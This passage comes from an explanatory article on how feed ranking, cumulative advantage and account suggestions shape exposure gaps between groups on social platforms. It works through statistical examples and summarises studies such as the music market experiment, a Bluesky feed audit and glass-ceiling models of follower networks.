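However, the audit cannot show how much of the decline was due to rank. Reddit moves posts up when they attract comments and votes, so a post may be both high in the list and busy because people find it interesting. The adjustments reduce this problem, but they can't account for qualities the researchers didn't measure. Oddly, posts with a higher score (upvotes minus downvotes) were also less likely to stay near the top once the other features were held constant, which suggests that something is missing from the models. The randomised experiment gives much better evidence that position has an effect, while the audit gives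 a rough idea of how far down the list that effect might extend.

### The cutoff

Position bias affects posts that make it into the feed, but most candidate posts don't. X, for example, ranks a few thousand posts per visit and keeps 50, which is the top 1.7% if there are 3,000 candidates.

Suppose that scores in two groups, A and B, are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. This difference is small. A random member of A would outscore a random member of B 56% of the time. The next table gives the results when a platform shows everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it. The cutoff is in standard deviations above B's average, and the last column assumes that the groups are equally large.

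| Cutoff | Share of A above it | Share of B above it | Ratio, A to B | B's share of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9% | 50.0% | 1.16 | 46% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 15.9% | 1.34 | 43% |
| 2 | 3.59% | 2.28% | 1.58 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.256% | 0.135% | 1.89 | 35% |

The difference between the groups is the same in every row, but the ratio grows as the platform becomes more selective. A bell curve falls proportionally faster the further it gets from its average, and any high score is further above B's average than A's. At a score of *x*, there are exp(0.2*x* − 0.02) members of A for each member of B, which is 1.20 at one standard deviation, 1.46 at two and 1.79 at three. The ratios in the table are slightly higher because they include everyone above the cutoff.

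The same formula implies that B's members are scarcest at the very top of the feed. Those places get the most attention, so position bias adds to the effect of the cutoff.

As the cutoff rises, the ratio between the groups grows but the difference affects fewer people. At a cutoff of 1, A has about 53 more members per thousand above the line than B. At a cutoff of 3, it has only about one more per thousand. Almost everyone in both groups is then below the line, and the gap between the groups is small compared with the gap between the few people above the line and everyone else.

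### When the ratio doesn't grow

The calculation assumes a single score, the same cutoff for both groups, and bell-shaped score distributions with equal spread. Real scores may not meet these conditions, and the results can change a lot when they don't.

The shape of the upper end of the score distribution matters most for very selective feeds. If scores thin out exponentially, which is slower than in a bell curve, the same difference of 0.2 standard deviations gives a ratio of 1.22 at every high cutoff. If they thin out even more slowly, so that a few scores are enormous, the ratio gets closer to 1 as the cutoff rises. Researchers therefore can't calculate the gap at the top from the two averages alone.

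Differences in spread can matter as much as differences in average. The first column of ratios below repeats the earlier case. In the second, the averages are equal but A's standard deviation is 10% larger. In the third, A's average is again 0.2 higher, but B's standard deviation is 10% larger.

| Cutoff | A has a higher average | A has a wider spread | A has a higher average, B a wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
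| 1 | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 2.37 | 0.80 |

At a cutoff of 3, a 10% wider spread helps A more than the higher average did. In the last column, B gets more exposure per member than A once the cutoff exceeds 2.2, even though B's average score is lower. As with a minority's share of the top *k* places, the result depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

### Scores with different amounts of error

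A platform may also score small groups and new users less accurately, because it usually has less data about them. Whether this helps or hurts them depends on how the system handles scoring errors.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies two groups with the same distribution of true quality, where a decision-maker sees each person's quality plus random noise. The noise averages zero, so the scores are not biased against either group, but it varies more in one group. The paper proves that if the decision-maker picks the highest scores and selects fewer than half of the candidates, a larger share of the noisier group gets in, because noise spreads out that group's scores and puts more of them at the top. If the decision-maker selects more than half, a smaller share of the noisier group gets in, because noise also puts more of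 its scores at the bottom.

A decision-maker who knows how noisy the scores are can estimate quality more accurately by moving each score towards the average, and moving the noisier ones further. Suppose true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the well-known group and 1 in the little-known group. The best estimate of someone's quality is then their score divided by (1 + the square of the noise's standard deviation). A score of 3 becomes 3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4 in the well-known group and 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 in the little-known group.

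With 10,000 people in each group and a cutoff of 2, this adjustment reverses the result:

| Scores used | Well-known group above 2 | Little-known group above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 368 | 787 |
| Adjusted | 127 | 23 |

The little-known group goes from having more than twice as many people above the cutoff as the other group to having less than a fifth as many, although true quality is the same in both. Emelianov and colleagues proved that this reversal is general. When fewer than half of the candidates get in, selecting by adjusted score admits a smaller share of the noisier group.

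A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement is probably closer to the adjusted case. A model that learns to predict accurately will tend to give middling predictions when it has little information, and posts with middling predictions don't reach the top of the feed.

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) shows how large this effect can be with an example from college admissions. A college has 12,000 applicants for 500 places, and staff read applications in order of the applicant's predicted probability of being qualified. The model has a lot of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and it gives 1,000 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives all of them 0.1.

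These predictions are calibrated, so about 10% of the applicants with a predicted probability of 0.1, for example, are qualified. The average prediction is also almost the same for both groups, at 0.099 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. But the 1,000 applicants with the highest predictions all belong to the majority, and about 900 of them are qualified. The staff therefore fill all 500 places after reading roughly 556 applications, none of them from the minority, which has about 200 qualified applicants.

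On a social platform, the equivalent would be a group whose posts all get the same modest score from the model, even though some would do very well if people saw them. A selective feed leaves them all out. X's boost for little-seen posts by small authors can work against this, since it doesn't require a high score first.

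## How early attention produces later attention

Cumulative advantage is a process in which attention already received raises the chance of receiving more. Being seen can improve later rank on a social platform, unlike in the last section's example, where the six job applicants had fixed scores. On X, where the scoring formula ignores past like counts, this happens indirectly, through follows, each viewer's history and the data used to train the model.

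The term "cumulative advantage" can describe one account or many. *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* (Bask and Bask, 2015) uses it for the way one person's advantage builds on itself, and uses "Matthew effect" for the resulting inequality between people, but neither idea involves groups. Whether cumulative advantage also widens a gap between two groups depends on how steeply exposure rises with past attention, whether audiences respond to the groups equally, and whether one group starts ahead.

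### Exposure in proportion to past likes

Imagine a platform that hands out exposure in proportion to past likes, and two groups whose posts viewers like at the same rate. Group A has 60 likes so far and group B has 40. The next like therefore goes to A with a probability of 60%. If it does, A's share becomes 61 ÷ 101, and otherwise it becomes 60 ÷ 101. A's expected share after the next like is:

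0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6

That is the share A already had. The same calculation works for every later like, so A's expected share stays at 60% however long the process runs. Mathematicians call this model a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the general result that a colour's share is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

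Luck can still move the actual share a lot. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), the share settles in the long run, but at a value that varies from run to run. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Under this kind of cumulative advantage, luck matters much less for large groups than for individuals. Suppose 100 accounts start with one like each, 60 of them in group A and 40 in group B. In the long run, the luckiest account ends up with about 5.2% of all likes on average and the unluckiest with about 0.01%. The Gini coefficient between accounts rises from 0 to about 0.5. Group A's share still averages 60%, the same as at the start, with a standard deviation of just under 5 percentage points, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out across dozens of accounts. With only three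 accounts in A and two in B, the standard deviation would be 20 points.

It doesn't correct a gap either. If group B has 45% of the accounts but got only 40% of the early likes, perhaps because its members joined later, its expected share stays at 40%. The gap in the number of likes grows from 20 when there are 100 in total to an expected 2,000 when there are 10,000.

A little spillover between the groups would shrink the gap, though slowly. Pemantle describes a variant of the urn model in which each draw adds balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number of the other. The two colours then always drift towards equal shares. If each draw adds ten balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the expected gap in shares halves each time the urn grows about 45-fold.

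### Slightly different like rates

Now suppose viewers like 5.2% of the posts they see from group A and 5.0% of those from group B. Exposure is still proportional to past likes, so each existing like brings both groups the same amount of new exposure. The percentage growth in A's likes is therefore always 5.2 ÷ 5.0 = 1.04 times that of B's.

Over many small steps, if B's likes multiply by *G*, A's multiply by *G* to the power 1.04. The ratio of A's likes to B's therefore multiplies by:

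*G*^1.04 ÷ *G* = *G*^0.04

This agrees with the theory of such urns. In the continuous-time version that *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) describes, each colour grows independently at its own rate. If the groups start with equal numbers of likes, the formula gives these results:

| Growth in B's likes (*G*) | Ratio, A to B | A's share of likes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 52.3% |
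| 1,000 | 1.32 | 56.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.74 | 63.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.29 | 69.6% |

B's likes have to double 25 times before the ratio doubles once. A single post will hardly ever grow that much. One that starts with 10 likes would need 10 million to reach the third row, and most feeds stop showing a post long before then. The effect is more plausible for follower counts, which can build up over years, but few accounts grow a millionfold. Chance would also hide the effect at first. With 100 accounts that start with one like each, tenfold growth adds about 2 percentage points to A's share, while chance alone typically moves it by nearly 5.

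The exponent is the relative difference between the two like rates, so a larger difference has a much greater effect on the ratio. With rates of 6% and 5%, the exponent is 0.2, and thousandfold growth makes the ratio 4 instead of 1.32.

### When the leader gets more than its share

Proportional exposure is a borderline case. If a group with 60% of the likes gets more than 60% of the next ones, its share tends to grow even when viewers like both groups equally. In an example from Pemantle's survey, someone repeatedly draws three balls from an urn containing two colours, returning each ball before drawing the next, and then adds a ball of whichever colour came up more often. A colour with 60% of the balls has a 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ = 64.8% chance of being the one added. Ignoring random variation, its share reaches 77% once the urn has grown tenfold and 95% once it has grown a hundredfold. Eventually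 one colour makes up nearly all the balls.

Sorting posts by number of likes also gives the leader more than its share, because of position bias. A post that is one like ahead gets the full benefit of first place. Suppose there is one post from each group, with the same like rates as before (5.2% for A's and 5.0% for B's). Every viewer looks at the first post, 60% also look at the second, and nobody likes both.

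| Post in first place | Likes for A's post per 1,000 viewers | Likes for B's post per 1,000 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| B's | 31.2 | 50.0 |

The post that is ahead gets more new likes, so it tends to stay ahead. If A's post leads, the ratio of likes approaches 52 ÷ 30 = 1.73, which took millionfold growth to reach under the proportional rule. If B's post leads, it can stay ahead by a ratio of 50 ÷ 31.2 = 1.60, even though viewers like it slightly less. A's post would be sure to overtake it only if more than 96% of viewers looked at the second place.

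Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) proved in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* that when people look more at higher-placed items and a website sorts items by past clicks, the order eventually stops changing. Several final orders may be possible, and in some of them a worse item permanently stays above a better one. They name Reddit, which used to sort comments by upvotes, as one of several sites that have used such a rule.

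In the example, if both posts start level and the difference in likes is treated as a random walk, group A's post finishes first 54% of the time. Each contest ends with one post getting 62.5% of the exposure and the other 37.5%, but which post wins is close to random. Over many separate contests, group A therefore gets only about 51% of the exposure. Strict sorting can make posts very unequal while leaving the groups almost equal.

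That changes if one group regularly starts ahead. Suppose B's post always begins with three more likes than A's, perhaps because its author has loyal friends. B's post then finishes first 87% of the time, and group B gets about 59% of the exposure, even though viewers in general like its posts slightly less. The three likes determine which post people see first while the totals are still small, though they would soon be a trivial part of either total.

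All of this assumes that each contest runs indefinitely. A feed that drops old posts keeps starting new contests. Over many contests, luck can even out between the groups, but a head start that one group has on every post remains.

### The music market experiment

Nobody can rerun history on a real platform to see whether a different post would have become popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem by running several copies of the same market at once. They invited 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers and young adults, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

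A randomly chosen fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The first of two experiments showed each participant the songs in a grid, in random order. The second showed them in a single column, sorted in the eight worlds from most to least downloaded. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who saw no counts. A song's success also varied more between worlds than chance differences in taste would explain. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

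Participants were randomly assigned to see the counts or not, so each experiment gives strong evidence that seeing other people's choices caused the extra inequality. Both inequality and unpredictability were higher in the second experiment, which fits the idea that sorting strengthens cumulative advantage. That comparison is weaker evidence because the layout also changed and the proportion of women among the participants rose from 36% to 74%, though the researchers don't think the change in recruitment had a substantial effect. The second experiment also can't show whether people were following the crowd or just clicking on what was at the top.

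The markets were also small, with about 700 participants in each world, and the typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where songs also get advertising and media coverage.

A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of a head start more directly. The researchers reversed the popularity ranking so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, this false popularity became real over time. Since the researchers had assigned the early popularity, the songs' quality can't explain the result.

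The two experiments show that early attention can make one song more popular than another, but neither compared groups of artists. This effect would produce a gap between groups only if one group got early attention more often.

### When the smaller category gains

Ranking by popularity can also favour the side with fewer sources. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) explains how. Suppose there are 3 left-leaning and 17 right-leaning news sites, and 100 readers, of whom 40 want left-leaning news, 40 want right-leaning news and 20 have no preference. If each reader clicks once and ignores the ranking, those who want left-leaning news give each left-leaning site about 13 clicks, while those who want right-leaning news give each right-leaning site about 2.4. The three left-leaning sites rise to the top, where they also pick up clicks from readers with no preference.

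In the model, moving up one place multiplies a site's chance of a click by β, a number greater than 1. Germano and colleagues prove that a category with less than 1 ÷ (1 + β) of the sites eventually gets more than half of all clicks if few readers have a firm preference. Their simulations suggest that having few sites also helps a category under looser conditions.

An experiment tested the idea on 786 people, using pictures of cats and dogs. Each participant saw a list of 20 buttons and clicked one to see and rate the picture behind it. The cats started at the top. In half the conditions, the list was re-sorted after each click to put the most-clicked pictures first, and in the other half the order stayed fixed.

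| Share of clicks on dogs | 3 dogs, 17 cats | 8 dogs, 12 cats | 12 dogs, 8 cats | 17 dogs, 3 cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by popularity | 71% | 76% | 69% | 53% |
| Fixed order | 27% | 40% | 37% | 44% |

With sorting, three dog pictures together got a larger share of clicks than seventeen did. The condition with eight dog pictures broke this pattern, but it happened to have more dog lovers. When the researchers simulated all four conditions with the same mix of people, the dogs' share fell steadily from 75% to 47% as the number of dog pictures rose. Each real condition had only about 100 participants and ran once, so a few chance early clicks may explain some of the differences.

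For social groups, the effect depends largely on the size of the interested audience relative to the number of posts. A minority that writes 15% of the posts and appeals specially to 15% of the users gets no extra clicks per post from its supporters. The model also assumes that, before ranking has any effect, readers with no preference split their clicks equally between the two categories, however many sites each contains. Each of the three left-leaning sites therefore starts with a one in six chance of getting such a reader's click, compared with one in 34 for each of the seventeen right-leaning sites. The experiment made participants likely to choose by category, since they couldn't see a picture before clicking. People scrolling through a feed react to particular posts, so the effect would probably be weaker there.

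Where the effect occurs, it can undermine attempts to reduce a category's reach. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some sites that spread fake news could increase total traffic to that kind of site, because the same readers would concentrate on those that remain.

### Seven feeds on a simulated platform

Morini and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who picked posts at random, so their simulation shows what different ranking rules do when no post is better than any other. In each simulated hour, active users could write a post, comment on one or react to one. Each feed held ten posts, all from the previous 72 hours.

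The popularity feeds put the posts with the most reactions first. The collaborative filtering feeds recommended posts based on overlapping likes, for example by showing a user what people with similar past likes had liked. Three of the seven feeds prioritized accounts the user followed. The table gives results for a network in which a few accounts have very many connections, as on real platforms. It omits a second version of collaborative filtering, which gave nearly the same results as the first.

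| Feed | Posts shown at least once | Creators shown at least once | Gini coefficient, creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 38.4% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Popularity | 1.8% | 50.9% | 0.73 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.7% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 93.2% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Followed accounts, popularity | 74.5% | 100% | 0.72 |
| Followed accounts, several signals | 97.8% | 100% | 0.42 |

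Under the popularity feed, more than 98% of posts never appeared on anyone's screen, and about half of the creators had no posts that did. A post without reactions ranks below every post that has some, and users can't react to a post they never see. The number of reactions a post had ten hours after publication predicted its later exposure almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean exactly the same order). With collaborative filtering, the correlation was close to zero.

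Morini and colleagues caution that collaborative filtering may not spread exposure as evenly on real platforms as it did in the simulation. Other studies have found that it favours popular items when it learns from records in which a few items already have most of the likes. In the simulation, reactions were random and old posts kept dropping out, so there was no lasting pattern of popularity to learn.

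Giving priority to followed accounts put every creator on at least one screen. But when the feed also sorted by popularity, exposure was about as unequal between creators as under the plain popularity feed (a Gini coefficient of 0.72 against 0.73). The combined feed also strongly favoured well-connected creators, whereas the plain popularity feed did not favour them.

A creator with more followers gets more early reactions, which raise a post's rank in a feed sorted by popularity. If two creators, one with 100 followers and one with 20, post at the same time, and every follower sees the post and 5% react, the first post gets five reactions and the second gets one. The first post then ranks higher for everyone who follows both creators, whereas reactions would make no difference in a feed sorted by time. It also has a better chance of reaching people who don't follow its creator, because in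 the simulation 40% of each feed came from the platform as a whole. The gap in exposure therefore becomes larger than the original fivefold gap in followers.

Sorting the feed of followed accounts by popularity instead of newest first gave creators with fewer than 30 connections almost no extra appearances, while the best-connected creators gained about 10,000 each over the 60 days. A feed that combined popularity with recency, shared topics and other signals still gave the best-connected extra appearances, but fewer than 2,000 each. Their advantage also shrank when the researchers used a network without very well-connected accounts, where the popularity-sorted feed of followed accounts had a Gini coefficient of 0.43.

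Because reactions were random, the ranking rule produced the concentration without differences in quality or taste. The simulation had no demographic groups, so these figures do not measure attention gaps between groups. A group with fewer connections would presumably lose exposure when a feed sorts followed accounts by popularity. The size of that loss would depend partly on who connects with whom, and the model left out homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves.

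### Identical posts on Bluesky

An audit of Bluesky offers some evidence from a real platform. Anyone on Bluesky can publish a custom feed that ranks posts by its own rules, and other users can subscribe to it. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 such feeds about every ten minutes between February and April 2026. They then looked for posts with identical text that different authors published within two hours of each other. Most of these posts were news and sports headlines, fan hashtags or greetings.

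Wang and Singhal compared 64,853 sets of identical posts across 250 feeds. In 33% of the sets, one copy was in the top 50 while another was missing. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten while another was missing. Neither the wording of the posts nor any of the 304 other features they tested, such as images and hashtags, can explain these differences.

An author's history on the feed predicted which copy of the same text ranked higher. Wang and Singhal measured exposure as 1 ÷ rank, so first place counts as 1, tenth place as 0.1 and a missing post as 0. Authors whose posts the researchers had never seen on a feed got 0.061 less exposure than authors they had seen, which is roughly the exposure of a post in sixteenth place. Even when the unseen author had more followers than the previously seen one, the unseen author's copy ranked lower in 74% of 746 comparisons.

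The result remained negative when the researchers left out any one of the 250 feeds. They also accounted for which copy came first, since a feed might remove later duplicates, and the result was only slightly smaller (0.049).

This is what one would expect if past exposure led to more exposure, but other explanations also fit. The comparison holds the text, the feed and the time constant, but not the author. For example, a feed might accept posts only from a fixed list of journalists, who would then appear repeatedly even if past attention had no effect on selection. A feed might also filter out accounts that look like spam. Wang and Singhal couldn't check these explanations because the rules of most of the feeds are not public. They also knew an author's history only from the start of their recordings, so some "new" authors may have appeared on the feed before.

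If newcomers are at a disadvantage, a group whose members joined recently would get less exposure than one whose members joined years ago, even with identical posts. The audit did not sort authors into social groups, so it can't show whether this happens. To test for feedback, the operator of a feed could pick some newcomers at random, show users a few of their posts, and see whether their later posts rank higher than those of the newcomers it didn't pick.

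## Account suggestions and the visibility of minorities

Followers are an especially lasting form of early attention, and platforms influence who gets them by suggesting accounts. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) cites estimates that suggestions produce more than half of the links on some social networks. The standard methods base suggestions on the network of who follows whom and don't use gender, race or any other group label. Their effect on a minority therefore depends on how people in that network choose their connections.

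### Homophily and preferential attachment

People prefer to connect with others like themselves (homophily) and with those who already have many connections (preferential attachment). Preferential attachment is cumulative advantage in a network. In its simplest version, an account with 100 followers gains new ones ten times as fast as an account with 10.

As in the Pólya urn, this makes individuals unequal but leaves each group's expected share unchanged. Homophily, however, can reduce a minority's share even when both groups have the same preferences.

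For example, suppose 30% of a network's accounts belong to a minority. A thousand newcomers join, 300 of them from the minority, and each looks at random accounts until they find one to follow. They always accept an account from their own group and accept one from the other group half the time. Of the minority newcomers, 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.35) = 46% follow a minority account, or 138 people. Of the majority newcomers, 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.70) = 18% do, or 124 people. The minority therefore gets 262 of the 1,000 new follows, or 26%. This is below its 30% share of accounts because both groups reject each other's accounts at the same rate, but more of the newcomers belong to the majority.

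### A model with suggestions

Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018), in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, studied what happens when a platform adds suggestions to a network with both tendencies. A glass ceiling is an invisible barrier that keeps members of a group out of top positions. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks*, a summary on a computer science blog, describes how the model network grows:

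1. A new user joins. With probability *r*, which is less than half, the user belongs to the minority.
2. The newcomer considers an account. Sometimes this is a random one. Otherwise, the newcomer picks a random user and copies one of that user's connections.
3. If the account belongs to the newcomer's own group, the newcomer connects to it. If it belongs to the other group, the newcomer connects with probability ρ (the Greek letter rho) and otherwise goes back to step 2.

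Copying produces preferential attachment, because an account with 100 followers is on ten times as many lists as an account with 10.

Some connections form through the platform's suggestions instead. The platform takes a two-step random walk, moving from the user to a random account the user follows, then to a random account that this second account follows, and suggests the account where the walk ends. The user accepts or refuses by the same rule as in step 3.

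The next table shows how these rules affect the minority's share of follows in the long run. It assumes that the minority has 30% of the accounts, that ρ is 0.5 in the rows with refusals, and that people who refuse an account get another.

| How people find accounts | Refusals across groups | Minority's share of follows |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 30% |
| Half at random, half by copying | None | 30% |
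| At random | Half | 26% |
| Half at random, half by copying | Half | 23% |
| As in the previous row, but half of all follows come from suggestions | Half | 18% |

Suggestions lower the minority's share of follows because the account in the middle of each walk usually belongs to the majority. Just before the platform introduces suggestions, 77% of follows go to majority accounts, and those accounts give only 15% of their own follows to the minority. As a result, only 22% of walks end at a minority account, slightly less than the minority's 23% share of follows. Refusals then reduce its share of accepted suggestions to 20%. Later walks pass through the follows created by accepted suggestions, which lowers the minority's share further.

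### Why the gap is largest at the top

Stoica and colleagues also proved a result about very popular accounts. In their model, the number of accounts with *k* connections follows a power law, meaning that it is roughly proportional to *k*^−β for large *k*. A higher exponent β means fewer very popular accounts. Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, gives the order of the exponents, where β′ is the exponent with suggestions:

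β′(minority) > β(minority) > 3 > β(majority) > β′(majority)

The minority's exponent is already higher without suggestions. Adding suggestions raises it further and lowers the majority's. The theorem holds for any minority smaller than half and any ρ strictly between 0 and 1.

To see what a gap in exponents means, suppose the minority's is 3.2 and the majority's is 2.8. The ratio between a minority member's chance of having *k* followers and a majority member's is then proportional to:

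*k*^−3.2 ÷ *k*^−2.8 = *k*^−0.4

Each tenfold increase in followers multiplies this ratio by 10^−0.4, or about 0.4. The ratio of the two groups' chances of having at least *k* followers changes by the same factor. The table assumes that the minority has 30% of the accounts and that members of both groups are equally likely to have 10 followers. The last column uses exponents of 3.3 and 2.7 to show what happens if suggestions increase the difference between them.

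| Followers | Ratio of chances, minority to majority (3.2 and 2.8) | Minority's share of such accounts (3.2 and 2.8) | Minority's share of such accounts (3.3 and 2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 15% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 3% | 0.7% |

The minority's share keeps falling as the number of followers rises.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it applies to a network that has grown for a long time. It also depends on homophily, because if ρ were 1, nobody would refuse anyone and suggestions would have no gap to widen. According to the paper, in a passage The Morning Paper quotes, the algorithms "do not create bias ex nihilo" (out of nothing). Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, object that the result requires many strong assumptions, including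 one particular way of generating suggestions.

### Simulated suggestions on Instagram

Stoica and colleagues also examined Instagram data. According to NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers*, the data covered 554,000 users in 2014 and 2015, before Instagram introduced suggested accounts. The researchers treated likes and comments as connections between users.

Women made up 54.43% of the users, but their share fell among users with more connections. Stoica and colleagues then calculated whom two common methods, the two-step random walk and the Adamic-Adar index, would have suggested. The Adamic-Adar index scores two people by the contacts they share, giving less weight to shared contacts who know many people. When they ranked users by how often these methods would suggest them, women's share fell much more sharply towards the top.

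Nobody on Instagram saw these suggestions. The comparison shows what two methods would have recommended based on a real network, but not what Instagram later recommended or whether users would have accepted the suggestions.

The size of the drop is also uncertain because published accounts disagree. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, a Columbia University news article (Martineau, 2018), reports that women made up 54% of the top 0.1% of users by engagement. *Inequality in graph algorithms* (Stoica, 2020) says that most of the users with the most connections were men. Both report that the simulated suggestions made women less visible.

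The data in *Gender-specific homophily on Instagram and implications on information spread* (Pignolet, Schmid and Seelisch, 2024) have limits too. The researchers started from the profile of Instagram's founder and found other users through lists of followers. They kept at most five random likes and comments per photo, so a user's total partly reflects how many photos that user posted. They also inferred gender from first names and left out ambiguous names.

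### Unequal homophily

Women were the majority in these data, so under the basic model they should have gained. Stoica and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to unequal homophily, meaning that men in their analysis favoured men more strongly than women favoured women. The Morning Paper reports that this held after controlling for how much users posted. Martineau gives the figures as 1.2 for men and 1.1 for women, where 1 means no preference.

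The difference is enough to reverse the gap. If everyone came across women's photos 54% of the time, women would direct 56.4% of their likes to women and men would direct 49.5% of theirs to women. With equally active users, women would get 53.2% of all likes, slightly less than their share of accounts. If both groups had a preference of 1.2, women would get 54.3%, slightly more than their share. The effect is less than one percentage point either way, so a large gap at the top would require copying or suggestions to amplify it.

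Pignolet and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about homophily from the same collection of data. They analysed 844,661 likes and comments and found that women interacted with each other more than twice as often as with men, while men had only a slight preference for other men.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Pignolet and colleagues used an index that doesn't adjust for group size. About 55% of the people who reacted to posts were women and 45% were men. If two thirds of the reactions to women's posts came from women, that would be 1.2 times the share expected without any preference. If 55% of the reactions to men's posts came from men, that would also be 1.2 times the expected share. Women would then score as more homophilic on the unadjusted index, although the preference is equally strong in both groups.

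The index also groups interactions by the gender of the person who posted the photo, so it measures who responds to women. Martineau's figures instead describe whom women respond to. Unequal homophily remains a plausible but unestablished explanation of the Instagram gap until someone applies one measure with both adjustments to the full data.

### When the majority looks outward

Espín-Noboa and colleagues tested many more combinations of homophily. They generated networks of 2,000 accounts in which the chance that account *i* follows account *j* is proportional to:

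*h*ᵢⱼ × (number of followers *j* already has)

The first factor is homophily, and the second is preferential attachment. Homophily is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If a group's homophily is 0.8, its members give a weight of 0.8 to accounts in their own group and 0.2 to accounts in the other. At 0.5 the group is neutral, and below 0.5 it is heterophilic, meaning its members prefer the other group.

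A simpler version of the model, without preferential attachment, shows why the majority's preferences matter so much. Suppose 80% of accounts belong to the majority and everyone follows the same number of people.

| Majority's homophily | Minority's homophily | Minority's share of follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 44% |

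In the first row, majority users direct 0.2 × 20 ÷ (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80) = 6% of their follows to the minority. In the last row, they direct half. Because majority users make up most of the network, the minority's share of all follows is then more than twice its share of accounts.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues then ranked the accounts in their networks with two algorithms. PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, scores an account by how often someone who follows links at random would reach it. Who-to-Follow, which Twitter used to suggest accounts, takes random walks from a user to find a "circle of trust" and then ranks the accounts that people in this circle follow.

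Both algorithms gave minorities less than their share of top places when the majority was homophilic, roughly their share when it was neutral, and more when it was heterophilic. PageRank under-represented a minority of 10% when the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and at least as high as the minority's. The pattern usually held from the top 5% of accounts to about the top 80%, so a longer list would not have helped much.

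In networks with preferential attachment but no homophily, PageRank scores were distributed unequally among individuals, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.5, but fairly between the groups. Adding homophily increased inequality and often put one group or the other at a disadvantage.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that a minority facing a homophilic majority can improve its rank by becoming even more homophilic. But a better rank doesn't necessarily bring a larger audience outside the group. In the third row of the table, the minority gets more than its share of follows, but about four fifths of them come from its own members, and majority users still direct only 6% of theirs to it.

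The model treats all members of a group alike and considers only one characteristic at a time. In real networks, Espín-Noboa and colleagues found that homophily and preferential attachment together best explained the PageRank results for links between political blogs and between Wikipedia pages about American politicians. Preferential attachment alone explained the results better for physics citations and a network of retweets.

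### Repeated suggestions

When people accept suggestions, they change the network on which the platform bases new ones, an effect that a ranking of one fixed network does not capture. Fabbri and colleagues simulated this feedback with a sample of 500,000 users from Tuenti, a Spanish social network. They divided the users by age and changed some labels and links to create networks with different levels of homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of the users received three suggestions each, all friends of friends, and accepted one on average.

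Fabbri and colleagues measured exposure as the share of suggestions that pointed to the minority. A homophilic minority got more than its proportional share under every method they tested, including the one behind Twitter's suggestions. With that method, the minority's exposure kept growing throughout the simulation. A heterophilic minority got less than its proportional share, though the decline was small. How users chose among the suggestions made little difference, but none of the choice rules let users favour their own group.

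Unequal homophily probably explains why the minority also gained in a network where both groups were homophilic, a result that seems to contradict the glass ceiling model. Both groups directed 90% of their links to their own members, which is a much stronger preference for a minority with 30% of the accounts than for a majority with 70%. On the scale used by Espín-Noboa and colleagues, it corresponds to a homophily of about 0.95 for the minority and 0.79 for the majority. If users in both groups were equally active, the minority would have received 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of all links before the first suggestion.

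The minority's gains also went to few people. In a network with a small homophilic minority, the best-connected 1% of its members received more than three quarters of the group's exposure after only five rounds, so a group can gain exposure overall while most of its members receive little of it.

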